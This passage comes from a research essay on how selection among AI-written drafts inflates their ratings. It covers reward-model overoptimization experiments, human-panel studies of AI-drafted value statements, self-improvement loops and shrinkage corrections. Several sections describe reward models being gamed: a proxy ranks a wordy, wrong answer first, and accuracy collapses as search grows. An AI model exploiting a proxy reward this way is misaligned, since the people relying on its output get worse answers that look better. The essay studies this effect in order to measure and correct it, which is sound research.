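Aouad and colleagues then ran a larger version of the 2022 experiment. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Another language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts that people had typed into a public chatbot-comparison site, and the gold model judged 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on datasets ranging from 600 comparisons (two prompts) to 300,000 (all 1,000 prompts). They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest average gold gain at any $n$.

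This peak rose with the number of comparisons, much as predicted. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variance across ten training sets, compared with 80.3 percent for a curve based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 percent for one based on $M$. The results are therefore strong evidence against rapid growth in this range.

The experiments don't settle the exact formula. For the same proxy, a plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent of the variation, and the statistical test found no difference between it and the square root of the logarithm. With noisy labels, the plain logarithm did slightly better (95.4 against 95.1 percent). With noise-free labels, the square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. But the two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When scaled to meet at both ends, they differ by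 at most about 4 percent of the total rise, so even a very good fit can't separate them well.

The choice of formula makes little difference to someone planning a survey. Each doubling of the number of comparisons adds the same amount to the gain if the gain follows the logarithm, and slightly less than the previous doubling if it follows the square root of the logarithm.

The good fit also supports the theory less than it appears to. Nobody had compared any of the 8,192 answers on the test prompts, so in the theoretical model their expected gain would be zero. The proxies succeeded because they had learned which features of a text the gold model scores highly, and could detect those features in new answers. Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a rough stand-in for this generalisation but don't estimate it, and the theory fits only if $p$ is very small. The largest search had a KL divergence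 of 8.0, and $\ln M$ passes 8.0 at about 3,000 comparisons. If $p$ were close to 1, the formula would imply that further comparisons stop helping at around that point, but they kept helping up to 300,000.

Two other features of the test make the gains look easier to achieve than they would be for a panel. First, the researchers used gold scores to choose the best $n$ for each proxy. A panel's organisers would have no gold scores, so they would usually choose an $n$ that is too small or too large. The researchers' choice is also a mild case of the optimizer's curse, because it takes the highest point of a measured curve, though averaging over 128 prompts should keep the effect small. Second, the theory assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but in all four prompts the researchers examined, the scores had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

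#### When a third of the judgements are wrong

In a second set of runs, Aouad and colleagues added random errors to the judgements. Errors were most likely when the two answers had nearly equal gold scores, which is also when people are least consistent. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6 percent differed from the gold model's true preference. This was a severe test, since people in the kidney studies departed from their own usual answers 6 to 20 percent of the time.

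With noisy labels, the $\sqrt{\ln M}$ curve still explained about 95 percent of the variance for the smallest proxy and 95 to 96 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. The researchers did not run the largest proxy with noisy labels. These percentages show that the gain grew in the same way, but they don't measure its size, which noise presumably reduced. Aouad and colleagues suspect that a proxy needs more comparisons before the errors average out.

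A proxy can still learn from such labels, which is encouraging for anyone who relies on inconsistent human judges. But the errors in these labels were independent of each other. A bias shared by all the labels, such as a preference for reassuring language, would not average out, and the proxy would learn it too.

### Lowering the scores of unusual answers

If proxies fail mainly on unusual answers, a selector could do better by lowering those answers' scores. Yu, Wu and Block (April 2026) tested this idea in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network does this badly for answers unlike those it trained on, so its error indicates how unusual an answer is. The selector subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward model's score and keeps the answer with the highest result. Researchers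 call this pessimism because it penalizes answers that the reward model has little basis for judging.

The questions in this experiment had known answers, so Yu and colleagues did not need a gold model. GSM8K contains school-level maths problems, MATH-500 contains harder ones, and BigBench-Hard contains varied reasoning tasks. Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on GSM8K. The table shows each method's percentage of correct answers at its best $n$, then at $n = 512$.

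| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

With the reward model alone, accuracy fell on all three test sets, almost to zero on BigBench-Hard. The true score here is whether the answer is correct, so the decline isn't an artifact of how a gold model scores answers.

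The penalty prevented most of the damage. Yu and colleagues say that accuracy on GSM8K improved steadily with $n$ when they used both scores, but their table shows it falling from 82.6 to 81.1 percent. On the two harder sets, selection worked best when it ignored the reward model completely and chose the most ordinary answer. Organisers would therefore need to know how far to trust the ratings before deciding how heavily to weight the penalty, and without true scores they have no direct way to find out.

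Part of the improvement may come from selecting correctly formatted answers rather than from judging quality better. The instructions asked for the final answer in a particular format, but the reward model tended to give high scores to long, detailed answers whether or not they complied. In one case it ranked a wordy, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved that solution down to 996th, probably because it lacked the required format. A selector that favours typical answers will also favour correctly formatted ones, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this helps on the easier problems.

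Their theoretical analysis doesn't explain the fall either. They assume normally distributed answers and a reward model whose errors are unrelated to true quality. Under these assumptions, their formula for the winner's true value under ordinary best-of-$n$ matches the normal model's, so that value keeps rising as the search grows. They also prove that a suitable penalty would eventually close nearly all of the relative gap between the selected answer and the best one available.

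For value statements, a penalty of this kind would favour conventional drafts. That would be useful if ratings of novel drafts contain the largest errors, as they may. But the penalty would also count against a good draft that expresses an unfamiliar idea, and it would not stop a bland one that everyone likes at first reading.

### What carries over to a human panel

Unlike most of a panel's errors, a reward model's errors come from features of the text, such as its length, so it gives the same answer the same score every time. A longer search finds texts with more of those features. A rater's passing mood doesn't depend on the text, so a longer search can't find drafts that exploit it. If moods were a panel's only source of error, its results should look like the normal model, in which overrating grows but the winner's true value doesn't decline.

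Reactions that a whole panel shares are much more like a proxy's errors. If people overrate reassuring phrases, a search through many drafts will find the most reassuring ones, and the true value could then peak and fall as it did in the experiments. None of these studies shows how many drafts this would take with human raters. Sixteen drafts give a KL divergence of only 1.8, near the start of the curves that Gao and colleagues followed to 10, so a panel that reads every draft itself may never reach the decline.

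A drafter that screens its own work could easily reach that point. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on past ratings of value statements, uses it to score 8,000 drafts and shows a panel the best 16. This screening uses the same procedure as the experiments, so it would probably cause the same kind of overoptimization before the panel saw any drafts.

The gold score is also an imperfect stand-in for the truth. Gao and colleagues published the winning answers from one search for the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 attempts, the winner was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 30,000 attempts, the winner was an answer about a pothole that damages passing vehicles, which scored 0.55. The gold model rated the second answer higher, though most people would say it was worse.

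Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may be too similar to one another. If the gold model and the proxy both overvalue long answers, the gold score will keep rising after a person would say the answers are getting worse, and the experiment will understate the overrating. Their gold and proxy models all came from the GPT-3 family. Aouad and colleagues used models from different developers, which should reduce the problem, but the studies of AI judges found that such models can still share many errors.

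The subject matter also differs. About a third of the training prompts in the 2026 experiment concerned coding, and none of these researchers asked a model to choose among value statements. Testers can usually observe what makes one piece of code better than another, but two value statements may differ only in how they would handle cases that no rater thinks of.

Finally, the smooth curves are averages over many prompts, but a society would ratify its value statement only once. In the search about the sponge, the winner's gold score was -0.52 with one attempt, 0.48 with 10, -0.34 with 100 and 0.27 with 3,000. Someone who had run only that search could have concluded that more attempts help or that they hurt.

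## Selection tested against other people's ratings

A gold model can score any number of drafts, but it isn't a member of the public. Organisers could instead let one group of people pick the winner and ask other people to rate it. Suppose nine people have chosen draft 11, and nine fresh raters, drawn at random from the same public, now score it. Their errors had no influence on which draft won, so those errors average zero. If $R'_w$ is the winner's average score from the fresh raters, then

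$$E[R_w - R'_w] = E[R_w - V_w]$$

and the average drop between the two ratings equals the overrating. This works if the target value is the public's average score now, but not if it is what people would endorse after reflection.

In several studies, people judged texts that someone or something else had selected. Nearly all tested whether the selected texts were better than others, and did not measure how far the selected texts' scores dropped in the new ratings.

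### One rater selects and the others check

The closest test of the mechanism uses existing ratings. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) draws on datasets in which several people scored the same summaries, translations or stories. It selects items using one rater's scores and checks the result against the average of the other raters' scores.

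They gave every item a weight that grows exponentially with the selecting rater's score, rather than picking a single winner, and measured how much the other raters' weighted average rose. The selection is gentle if each extra point multiplies an item's weight by 1.1, but with a factor of 10, the top-rated items get nearly all the weight. The KL divergence, here called $d$, measures how far the weights are from equal.

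Their method, called PACE, forecasts the rise in the other raters' scores from two numbers:

$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt{d} + Bd$$

Let $Z$ be the selecting rater's score for an item, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let $J$ be the other raters' average score for that item, measured from the overall average. Then

$$A = \sqrt{2}\,E[JZ], \qquad B = E[JZ^2] - \tfrac{2}{3}E[JZ]\,E[Z^3]$$

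$A$ is large if the selecting rater tends to like what the others like. $B$ describes how the gain curves as selection gets stricter. It tends to be negative if the items this rater scored lowest are much worse than average while the ones scored highest are only slightly better. The term with $Z^3$ corrects for lopsided scores. In the normal model, $B$ is zero and $A$ is $\sqrt{2}$ times the factor $t^2/\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$ that determined the winner's true gain.

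Choi and colleagues estimated $A$ and $B$ from 30 percent of the items, then forecast the gain on the other 70 percent. For some of the summaries, they also used the AI model GPT-4o to select and checked its selections against human ratings. The table shows the actual gain at $d = 0.10$ and the average size of each forecast's error. Units differ by row.

| Items and selector | Actual gain | Error using $A$ and $B$ | Error using $A$ only | Error using reliability only |
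|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, one person | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.151 |
| Translations, one person | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 | 0.623 |
| Stories, one person | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.021 |

One person's ratings were therefore a useful guide to what others would like, and the forecast was off by only 4 to 17 percent of the gain.

The forecast in the last column did much worse. It resembles the normal model's rule that true gain depends on reliability, but it treats all the variation in the other raters' average as real differences in quality, when some of it is those raters' own error. It also assumes that the selector uses the same scale as the other raters, which GPT-4o may not do. The normal model could still be accurate if reliability were estimated from how closely different raters' scores move together.

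$B$ is harder to estimate than $A$. Between a quarter and a half of the uncertainty intervals for $B$ included zero, depending on the dataset. When Choi and colleagues replaced 1 percent of the stories' selecting scores with extremely high values, the new estimates of $B$ had almost no relation to the originals. A few extreme ratings could therefore mislead an organiser about when stricter selection stops helping.

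#### Why choosing between two drafts is already too much

Choi and colleagues vouch for their forecast only up to a KL divergence of $d = 0.10$, and picking the better-rated of two drafts has a divergence of 0.19. Even picking the better-rated draft three quarters of the time, and tossing a coin otherwise, would reach about 0.10. Choi and colleagues calculated the divergence for choices among 2 to 64 items, and only 4 of 2,101 cases were within the 0.10 limit. In those four, the selecting expert had given the top score to 85 to 89 percent of the items, so keeping a top-scored item changed little.

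Choosing among 16 drafts gives a divergence of 1.8. If the normal model held exactly, extrapolating the formula that far would cause little error, predicting a true gain of 0.68 points in the running example instead of 0.62. But the reward-model experiments found that gains can peak and then fall, and a formula fitted to very weak selection can't reliably predict where that happens.

Choi and colleagues' study differs from ratification in two other ways. They weighted items from a whole dataset, so some of the gain may come from favouring, say, articles that are easy to summarise, which a panel choosing among drafts of one statement can't do. And because they aimed to forecast the gain, their main results show how much the other raters' scores rose but don't compare this with the rise in the selecting rater's own scores. When a person selects, both sets of scores are on the same scale, so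 anyone with the datasets could calculate the overrating by subtracting the other raters' rise from the selecting rater's.

### Statements chosen for small groups

The items in those datasets had nothing to do with values. An older DeepMind system is closer to the propose-and-ratify design because it wrote statements on moral and political questions and chose among them. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), people in the UK, in groups of four or five, each wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model then used these opinions to write 16 candidate statements that the group might agree on.

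A reward model then predicted how much each person would agree with each candidate, given what that person had written. The system selected the candidate with the highest average prediction before showing it to the group. People rated it from 1 to 7 for agreement and for quality.

The group's ratings played no part in the selection, so its members were fresh raters in that sense. But their opinions shaped both the drafts and the choice among them, so they don't represent a wider public. To test how much this mattered, Bakker and colleagues sometimes left out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone. Those members agreed with the statement less than the others did, by 0.47 points, while the two sets of quality ratings differed by only 0.10. A statement fitted to some people evidently loses part of its appeal with others, even within one small group. (Selection is only part of the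 reason, because the model also wrote the candidates to suit the people it knew about.)

#### Rating everything twice

Everyone rated each statement twice in the same session, in a different random order each time. Bakker and colleagues used the repeats to measure each person's consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if the two sets of ratings are identical and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. Their version counts near misses as partial agreement. They excluded people who scored below 0.6, which left 1,164 of the 1,687 participants in the evaluations.

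This was a reasonable way to remove people who weren't paying attention, but a ratifying public would include the 31 percent who were removed, so its ratings would be noisier. The repeated ratings could also be used to test for the optimizer's curse, by measuring how far the rating of the statement each group rated highest the first time fell the second time.

#### What the preference rates measure

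Groups preferred the selected statements to those from two simpler versions of the system more than 70 percent of the time. Those versions used the same underlying language model with only a prompt. The full system had both extra training on highly rated statements and the selection step, so this result doesn't show how much selection contributed.

A better comparison is with the trained model writing only one statement, without selection. Selection raised the odds that a person would give a higher agreement rating by about 13 percent on familiar topics and 30 percent on new ones. The extra training had raised those odds by about 49 and 42 percent, respectively. When group members disagreed about the original question, everyone at least somewhat agreed with the system's statement in 40.8 percent of cases, compared with 31.9 percent without selection.

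Bakker and colleagues say selection helped about as much as using their large model instead of a small one, and the large model won 59.4 percent of comparisons with the small one. If the reward model had predicted the groups' ratings perfectly, the best of 16 statements would have beaten a single unselected one about 94 percent of the time. Under the normal model, a win rate of 59 percent suggests a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predictions and the groups' average ratings. This rough estimate implies that most of the winner's predicted lead was error.

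Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. The system picked one statement for the highest predicted average agreement and another for the highest predicted agreement from the least satisfied member. When real groups rated both, the least satisfied member was happier with the statement picked for average agreement. Bakker and colleagues suggest this is because the two criteria favour much the same statements, but errors in the predictions could also explain the result.

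The 65 percent figure comes from a comparison with human writing. Each person rated three selected statements and the opinions of the other three members of their group. Bakker and colleagues then compared the statement and the opinion that each person had rated highest, and the statement won 65 percent of the time. On new topics, it won 59.5 percent of the time. When they compared average ratings instead, statements won 78 percent of the time on familiar topics.

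The comparison of favourites uses each person's ratings both to pick their favourite AI statement and favourite opinion and to score them, so both scores are inflated. The inflation may not be equal. Overrating is greatest when the options are nearly equal in value, and three statements by one model are probably more alike than three people's opinions, so the 65 percent may be slightly too favourable to the AI. The opinions were also easy to beat, because nobody had written them to win agreement.

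The reward model learned from people's choices between pairs of statements, so its scores have no fixed scale and people's ratings can't simply be subtracted from them. But the scores can be used to predict how likely a person is to prefer one statement to another. If the model predicted that people would prefer the selected statement 80 percent of the time and they preferred it 59 percent of the time, the difference of 21 percentage points would be a measure of overrating.

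### The Habermas Machine

DeepMind's later system, the Habermas Machine, replaces the average of predicted scores with a simulated election. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), a language model writes 16 statements, a reward model predicts how each group member would rank them, and the system keeps the winner. It repeats this to produce four winners, which the members rank themselves to choose the group's statement. Up to 64 drafts therefore compete for each statement, though people read only four. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 as an example of how many candidates the language model might propose.

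The system counts both the predicted and the real rankings with the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements by how many people prefer each one. A statement that beats all the others wins. When majorities instead form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of victories from one statement to another, each only as strong as its weakest victory. The winner is the statement whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back.

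Tessler and colleagues prefer rankings to averages because averaging treats one person's 6 as equal to another's and gives more influence to people who exaggerate. Rankings also limit the effect of a single extreme score, though they don't remove the optimizer's curse.

After the vote, members write critiques of the winner, the system drafts revised statements from those critiques, and the group votes again. Finally, members choose between the original winner and the winning revision.

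*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports the main experiments, with 5,734 participants. Participants preferred the AI's statements to human mediators' statements, in 56 percent of cases according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. They also approved of the revised statements more than the originals, and the researchers repeated their findings with a sample chosen to match the UK population. Tessler and colleagues say that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed. In the 2022 results, by contrast, training the drafter seems to have helped more than selection.

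The 56 percent figure shows that people liked the selected statements somewhat better than the mediators', but not whether they liked them as much as the reward model had predicted.

Asking the same people again later also would not show whether their first ratings were too high, because discussion changed their opinions. Groups were less divided after using the system. If people come to agree with a statement while discussing it, their later ratings could stay the same or rise even if the first ratings were too high.

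The published data could still support a simple test. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses a version of the data in which each person in a group of five ranked four AI-written statements. A researcher could pick the statement with the best average rank among four of the people, then check where the fifth ranked it. If everyone ranked at random, the winner's average rank would be about 1.8 among the four whose rankings were used to pick it and 2.5 for the fifth, while complete agreement would make the two ranks equal. The difference in the actual data would show how much of a winner's lead among four people carries over to one more person who took part in the same discussion.

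### Slates of statements and AI voters

Some methods select a slate of statements instead of a single winner. The best-known framework for this is generative social choice, from Fish and colleagues. According to *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), it offers guarantees that the slate represents people's written opinions in proportion to how common they are. A slate avoids forcing one text on people who disagree, but each statement on it is still selected, so its estimated support can still be too high. The guarantees also cover only the opinions that went into the process, so only ratings from new participants can show how other people would rate the slate.

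Low and colleagues had AI agents vote on people's behalf. On their public platform, each user's agent interviews the user, writes an opinion, may propose a statement, and ranks everyone's proposals. The platform then uses the Schulze method to pick a winner. By May 2026 it had 159 agents and had hosted 140 deliberations.

The agents seem to share many of their errors. Opinions they wrote without first interviewing the user about the topic were more alike than opinions based on such interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. When a statement wins among similar agents, much of its lead may come from a preference in the underlying models that few users share.

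Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement, but they used two AI judges instead of fresh human raters and covered only ten deliberations. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) cites 2,000 expert evaluations showing that AI judges consistently overrate AI responses. Zaghouani recommends human raters and would let people veto any AI-written statement, partly because he expects systems like these to over-optimise for agreement.

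### Whole constitutions and single principles

The best available test of AI constitutions with new participants is Bell and colleagues' comparison of two finished texts, each produced by a different method. Both methods infer principles from people's judgements of AI answers. The older one, Inverse Constitutional AI, uses only people's choices. Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, also uses people's reasons for their choices and their general statements about how AI should behave.

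To build their constitution, Bell and colleagues had a language model turn the reasons and statements into principles, grouped similar ones, and scored each group. For principles based on reasons, the score was the share of relevant choices that the principle predicted correctly. For principles based on general statements, it was a measure of how similar the statements in a group were. They kept the top five of each kind. They chose the five based on reasons from 622 groups, so many that some could easily have scored high by luck.

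Bell and colleagues reduced the role of luck in the scores by dividing the number of correct choices by the number of relevant choices plus 9. A principle that was right in 5 out of 5 cases therefore scores 0.36, while one that was right in 80 out of 100 scores 0.73. Without the added 9, the first principle would have ranked higher.

Fifty-one new participants then read both constitutions side by side. Forty-one preferred the grounded one for themselves and ten preferred the other. The split was almost the same for governing AI in the United States (40 to 10, with one tie). Another 50 people rated single principles from the two constitutions without knowing which text they came from. On a five-point scale, principles from the grounded constitution averaged 4.44 for personal agreement and those from the other averaged 4.57, a difference that chance could explain. Bell and colleagues report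 a significant difference on only one of seven further qualities, but their table seems to show two, fairness and resistance to distortion, both favouring the older method.

Bell and colleagues plausibly conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. Concern for accurate information was the most common reason people gave for their choice of constitution, yet the principle about it ranked only tenth out of 20 when people rated principles individually. A reader has to read a whole constitution to notice that it omits safety or truthfulness.

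But the two surveys also asked for different kinds of judgement. Choosing between two texts side by side can reveal a small preference that separate ratings would miss, especially when most ratings are near the top of the scale. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask people to rate each whole constitution on its own, or to compare single principles side by side.

Either explanation is a problem for organisers who build a constitution by collecting ratings of individual principles and keeping the highest-rated ones, as CoVal did with its criteria. If people like nearly all the principles about equally, most of the difference between the principles' ratings is error, and the top ones will be heavily overrated. The top principles might also work poorly together as a constitution.

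The study can't measure overrating because its selection scores were not predictions of how people would rate the text. Bell and colleagues say that the scores are not a valid expression of support and that people should discuss and ratify any constitution the method produces.

### Winners can beat a baseline and still be overrated

Comparing a winning draft with a baseline can't reveal overrating, as two imaginary panels show. Each panel picks the draft it rates highest out of 16. The first is the panel from the running example, where the drafts' target values and the panel's errors both have a standard deviation of 0.5. For the second, the standard deviation is 0.4 for target values and 0.21 for errors. If fresh raters compared each winner with an average draft, both winners would lead by about 0.62 points. But the first winner's original rating would be 0.62 points too high, and the second's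 only 0.17 points too high.

To tell them apart, a researcher needs the winner's original rating and a later one on the same scale. The table shows how close each project comes to having both.

| Project | What selected the winner | Candidates searched | Who judged the result | Can the ratings be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | One person's scores, or GPT-4o's | A whole dataset, very gently | Other people who had rated the same items | Yes, when a person selects |
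| Bakker and colleagues | A reward model | 16 | The group whose opinions the system used | As win rates only |
| Habermas Machine | Predicted rankings, then the group's own | 16 for each of four finalists | The same group | As ranks only |
| Bell and colleagues | Automatic scores | Hundreds of groups of principles | 101 new people | No |
| Low and colleagues | AI agents' rankings | Every statement the agents proposed | Two AI judges | No |

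Only Choi and colleagues' data would allow the subtraction directly, and those ratings are of summaries, translations and stories.

### An experiment that would measure the overrating

In the missing experiment, an AI writes 16 drafts of a value statement. Researchers recruit 18 people at random from the public whose opinion matters, and each person rates every draft without discussing it with the others. The researchers then randomly assign nine people to a selecting panel and nine to a checking panel. They take the draft that the selecting panel rated highest and subtract the checking panel's rating of it from the selecting panel's rating.

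Both panels should read the same drafts under the same conditions. If the checking panel saw only the winner, its ratings could differ because people judge a text differently on its own than among 15 others. One panel may also be more generous than the other, but the researchers can correct for this by subtracting each panel's average over all the drafts from its ratings.

If the running example's numbers are right, the drop averages 0.62 points with a standard deviation of about 0.64 across trials, so a single trial would show very little. Forty trials, each with new drafts and 18 new people, would estimate the average drop with a standard error of about 0.1 points. Bakker and colleagues recruited 3,211 people and paid them £15 an hour on average. At that rate, an hour from each of the 720 people needed here would cost about £11,000. The researchers could get a more precise estimate from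 the same ratings by swapping the two panels' roles, or by dividing each trial's 18 people in many different ways.

The researchers could also use the same ratings to measure how overrating grows with the number of drafts, by picking a winner from only two of the drafts, then four, then eight. With the running example's numbers, the normal model predicts drops of 0.20, 0.36, 0.50 and 0.62 points for 2, 4, 8 and 16 drafts. A much steeper rise would suggest that the errors have heavier tails than the model assumes, or that some drafts get much less consistent ratings than others.

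The researchers should keep inconsistent raters in the sample unless the real process would exclude them too. Removing the least consistent third of raters, as Bakker and colleagues did, would make the overrating look smaller than it would be among the general public.

A second version of the experiment could test an AI that screens its own drafts. The AI would write 1,000 drafts and score them with a reward model. People would rate 16 random drafts and the 16 highest-scoring ones, mixed together. The researchers would use the random drafts to convert the reward model's scores to the seven-point scale. If the converted scores correctly predicted people's ratings of other random drafts but were too high for the top 16, the excess would be the overrating that screening caused.

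Neither version would detect a mistake that the whole public makes on first reading. To detect one, the researchers would need another group from the same public to work through difficult cases before rating the drafts.

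## Measuring the winner again and correcting its rating

Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence has to come from other fields. Governments and companies often pick the option with the best estimate and later learn how it turned out, so their records can show how far winners fall short of their estimates.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, studied 5,610 decisions about transport infrastructure projects from 2000 to 2014, each with 1 to 33 alternatives. In total, the chosen alternatives cost $2.77 billion more than estimated. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö attribute only about 24 percent of this overrun to systematic bias, which includes the usual explanations of optimism and promoters understating costs to win approval. They attribute the rest to selection. If they are right, correcting the systematic bias in the estimates would have left most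 of the overrun in place.

That split is itself an estimate. Nobody knows what the rejected alternatives would have cost, so Vilkkumaa and Liesiö had to infer the split from a statistical model of true and estimated costs. They also show that the usual method, which compares estimated and actual costs for the chosen projects alone, tends to overestimate the share due to systematic bias.

### AI systems that choose among their own revisions

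Self-improvement loops provide more direct evidence, because researchers can measure the winner a second time. In each round of Hu and Tang's complete loops, the model adopted the best of its four new instructions only if it beat the current one on a fixed set of selection questions. After 20 rounds, the researchers scored the final instruction on 600 questions not used in the selection.

With 16 selection questions, the loop's own score for its final instruction was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on the 600 other questions across four settings. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Before starting the runs, Hu and Tang had written down the hypothesis that the gap would shrink. It shrank in all four settings, though chance could explain the difference in one of them.

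Much of the gap arose in the first round. The 16 questions overstated the gain from the first adopted instructions by 9.1 points on average. The normal model, adjusted for the rule that a new version must beat the old one, predicted 9.0. The close match is partly luck, since the model was too high by 4 points in one setting and too low by 6 in another. After 11 to 20 rounds with the same 16 questions, the overstatement was 13.6 points. If organisers send revised drafts back to the same nine people, the overstatement could grow in a similar way, because those people's lasting tastes would influence every round.

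The overstatement was also large when the starting instruction was already good. The table shows the gains in percentage points for a model rewriting its own instruction and for GEPA, a published tool that improves instructions automatically. TREC tests how well a model sorts questions by type, and Banking77 tests how well it recognises what a bank customer wants.

| System and task | Reported gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Reported gain, 256 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
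|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own instruction, TREC | 12.5 | -2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Own instruction, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

There was little left to improve, so most of the apparent progress was luck. In the first row, only about 5 percent of the rewrites were real improvements. A panel could be in the same position if a capable AI gave it 16 drafts that were all good and very similar.

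### Shrinking the winner's rating

One way to correct a winning rating uses only the ratings that organisers already have. They move the rating toward the average in proportion to how unreliable the ratings are:

$$\text{corrected rating} = \text{average} + \text{reliability} \times (\text{rating} - \text{average})$$

In the running example, where the reliability is one half, the winner's average lead of 1.25 points shrinks to about 0.62. This lowers its average rating from 5.25 to about 4.62, which is its average target value. Draft 11's rating of 5.9 would shrink to 4.95. If the whole population would give draft 11 a 5.4, this correction is too large. Shrinkage is accurate on average over many panels, but it doesn't show whether a particular draft was lucky.

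If the ratings of all drafts have equally large errors, the correction shrinks every rating by the same proportion and the ranking stays the same. The correction then changes only the rating the organisers announce and whether the winner meets a minimum. If the minimum is 5, for instance, a rating of 5.25 passes but one of 4.62 does not.

If some drafts' ratings have larger errors than others, shrinkage can change which draft wins. Suppose a divisive draft has a rating of 5.4 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.8, while a clear draft has a rating of 5.0 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The reliability is 0.28 for the first rating and 0.74 for the second. The corrected ratings are 4.39 and 4.74, so the organisers should adopt the clear draft.

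Organisers also have to estimate the reliability. They can work out the error variance from how much the nine raters disagree about each draft, then subtract it from the variance of the 16 average ratings to estimate how much the drafts really differ. But 16 ratings are too few to estimate a variance well. In the running example, the estimated reliability would typically fall between about 0.2 and 0.6, which would put the corrected rating of a draft with a 5.25 between 4.3 and 4.8. Hu and Tang had the same difficulty, as their reliability estimates from a single run with 16 questions had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21.

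Even so, shrinkage worked well on average in their experiments. When they tested it on individual choices among four rewrites, the winners' advantage was overstated by 5.0 points before correction and was within 0.6 points of the true value afterward. Across 151 complete runs with 16 questions, shrinking each adopted gain removed most of the average overstatement. But errors in particular settings ranged from -8.5 to +5.8 points, because shrinkage can't correct an error that all the candidates share.

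#### The replications at Meta

In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) tested shrinkage on 167 Meta experiments, each of which randomly assigned users or advertisers to an old or new version of a product. Meta had repeated these experiments with new participants, so the researchers could check whether shrinking the first result brought it closer to the second.

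Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average difference between the two results, ignoring its direction, from 0.128 percentage points to 0.112. A new method, hybrid shrinkage, reduced it to 0.101, which is 21 percent below the uncorrected difference. The second result contains error too, so even a perfect correction would have left some difference.

These figures don't show how large the winner's curse was, because they count an underestimate the same as an overestimate. An earlier version of the paper, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), also reports that the uncorrected 90 percent uncertainty intervals were correct 92 percent of the time. A severe curse should have made that rate much lower, so the overstatement in these experiments was probably modest.

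Hybrid shrinkage trusts extreme results more than ordinary shrinkage does. In the notation of the normal model, with $L$ for a draft's lead over the average, it replaces $t^2$ in the reliability formula with

$$v = \frac{L^2 + t^2}{4}$$

which increases with the lead. In the running example, it would shrink a lead of half a point to 0.17 instead of 0.25, but a lead of 1.25 only to 0.81 instead of 0.62. Draft 11 would keep 1.51 of its 1.9 points.

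Hybrid shrinkage helps if a few options are much better than the rest, as Mudd and colleagues believe is true of Meta's experiments. If target values are normal, as in the running example, it leaves the winner overrated by about 0.2 points. If the errors have a heavy tail, it shrinks the least reliable ratings the least. Organisers would therefore need to know whether target values or errors have the heavier tail.

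### Asking a second panel

Organisers can avoid most of these assumptions by asking new raters to rate only the winning draft. With 36 new raters, this adds 36 ratings to the first panel's 144. The average of the new ratings alone has a standard error of 0.25 points, or 0.30 if people's general generosity also varies by a point. That is somewhat more precise than shrinkage, which in the running example has a typical error of 0.35 points even when the organisers know the reliability exactly. With only nine new raters, the standard error would be 0.5 points, which is less precise than shrinkage.

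The organisers can also combine the two methods. If they treat the shrunken rating as their best estimate and update it with the 36 new ratings, the typical error falls to 0.20 points.

Hu and Tang tested a similar check. They scored a loop's first and latest instructions on 64 questions the loop had never used for selection. This took about a tenth of the resources needed to run the loop. The check removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. But 5.7 points was still as large as a typical gain, so a single check often couldn't show whether the instructions had improved. They estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

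#### Should the fresh raters have helped to choose?

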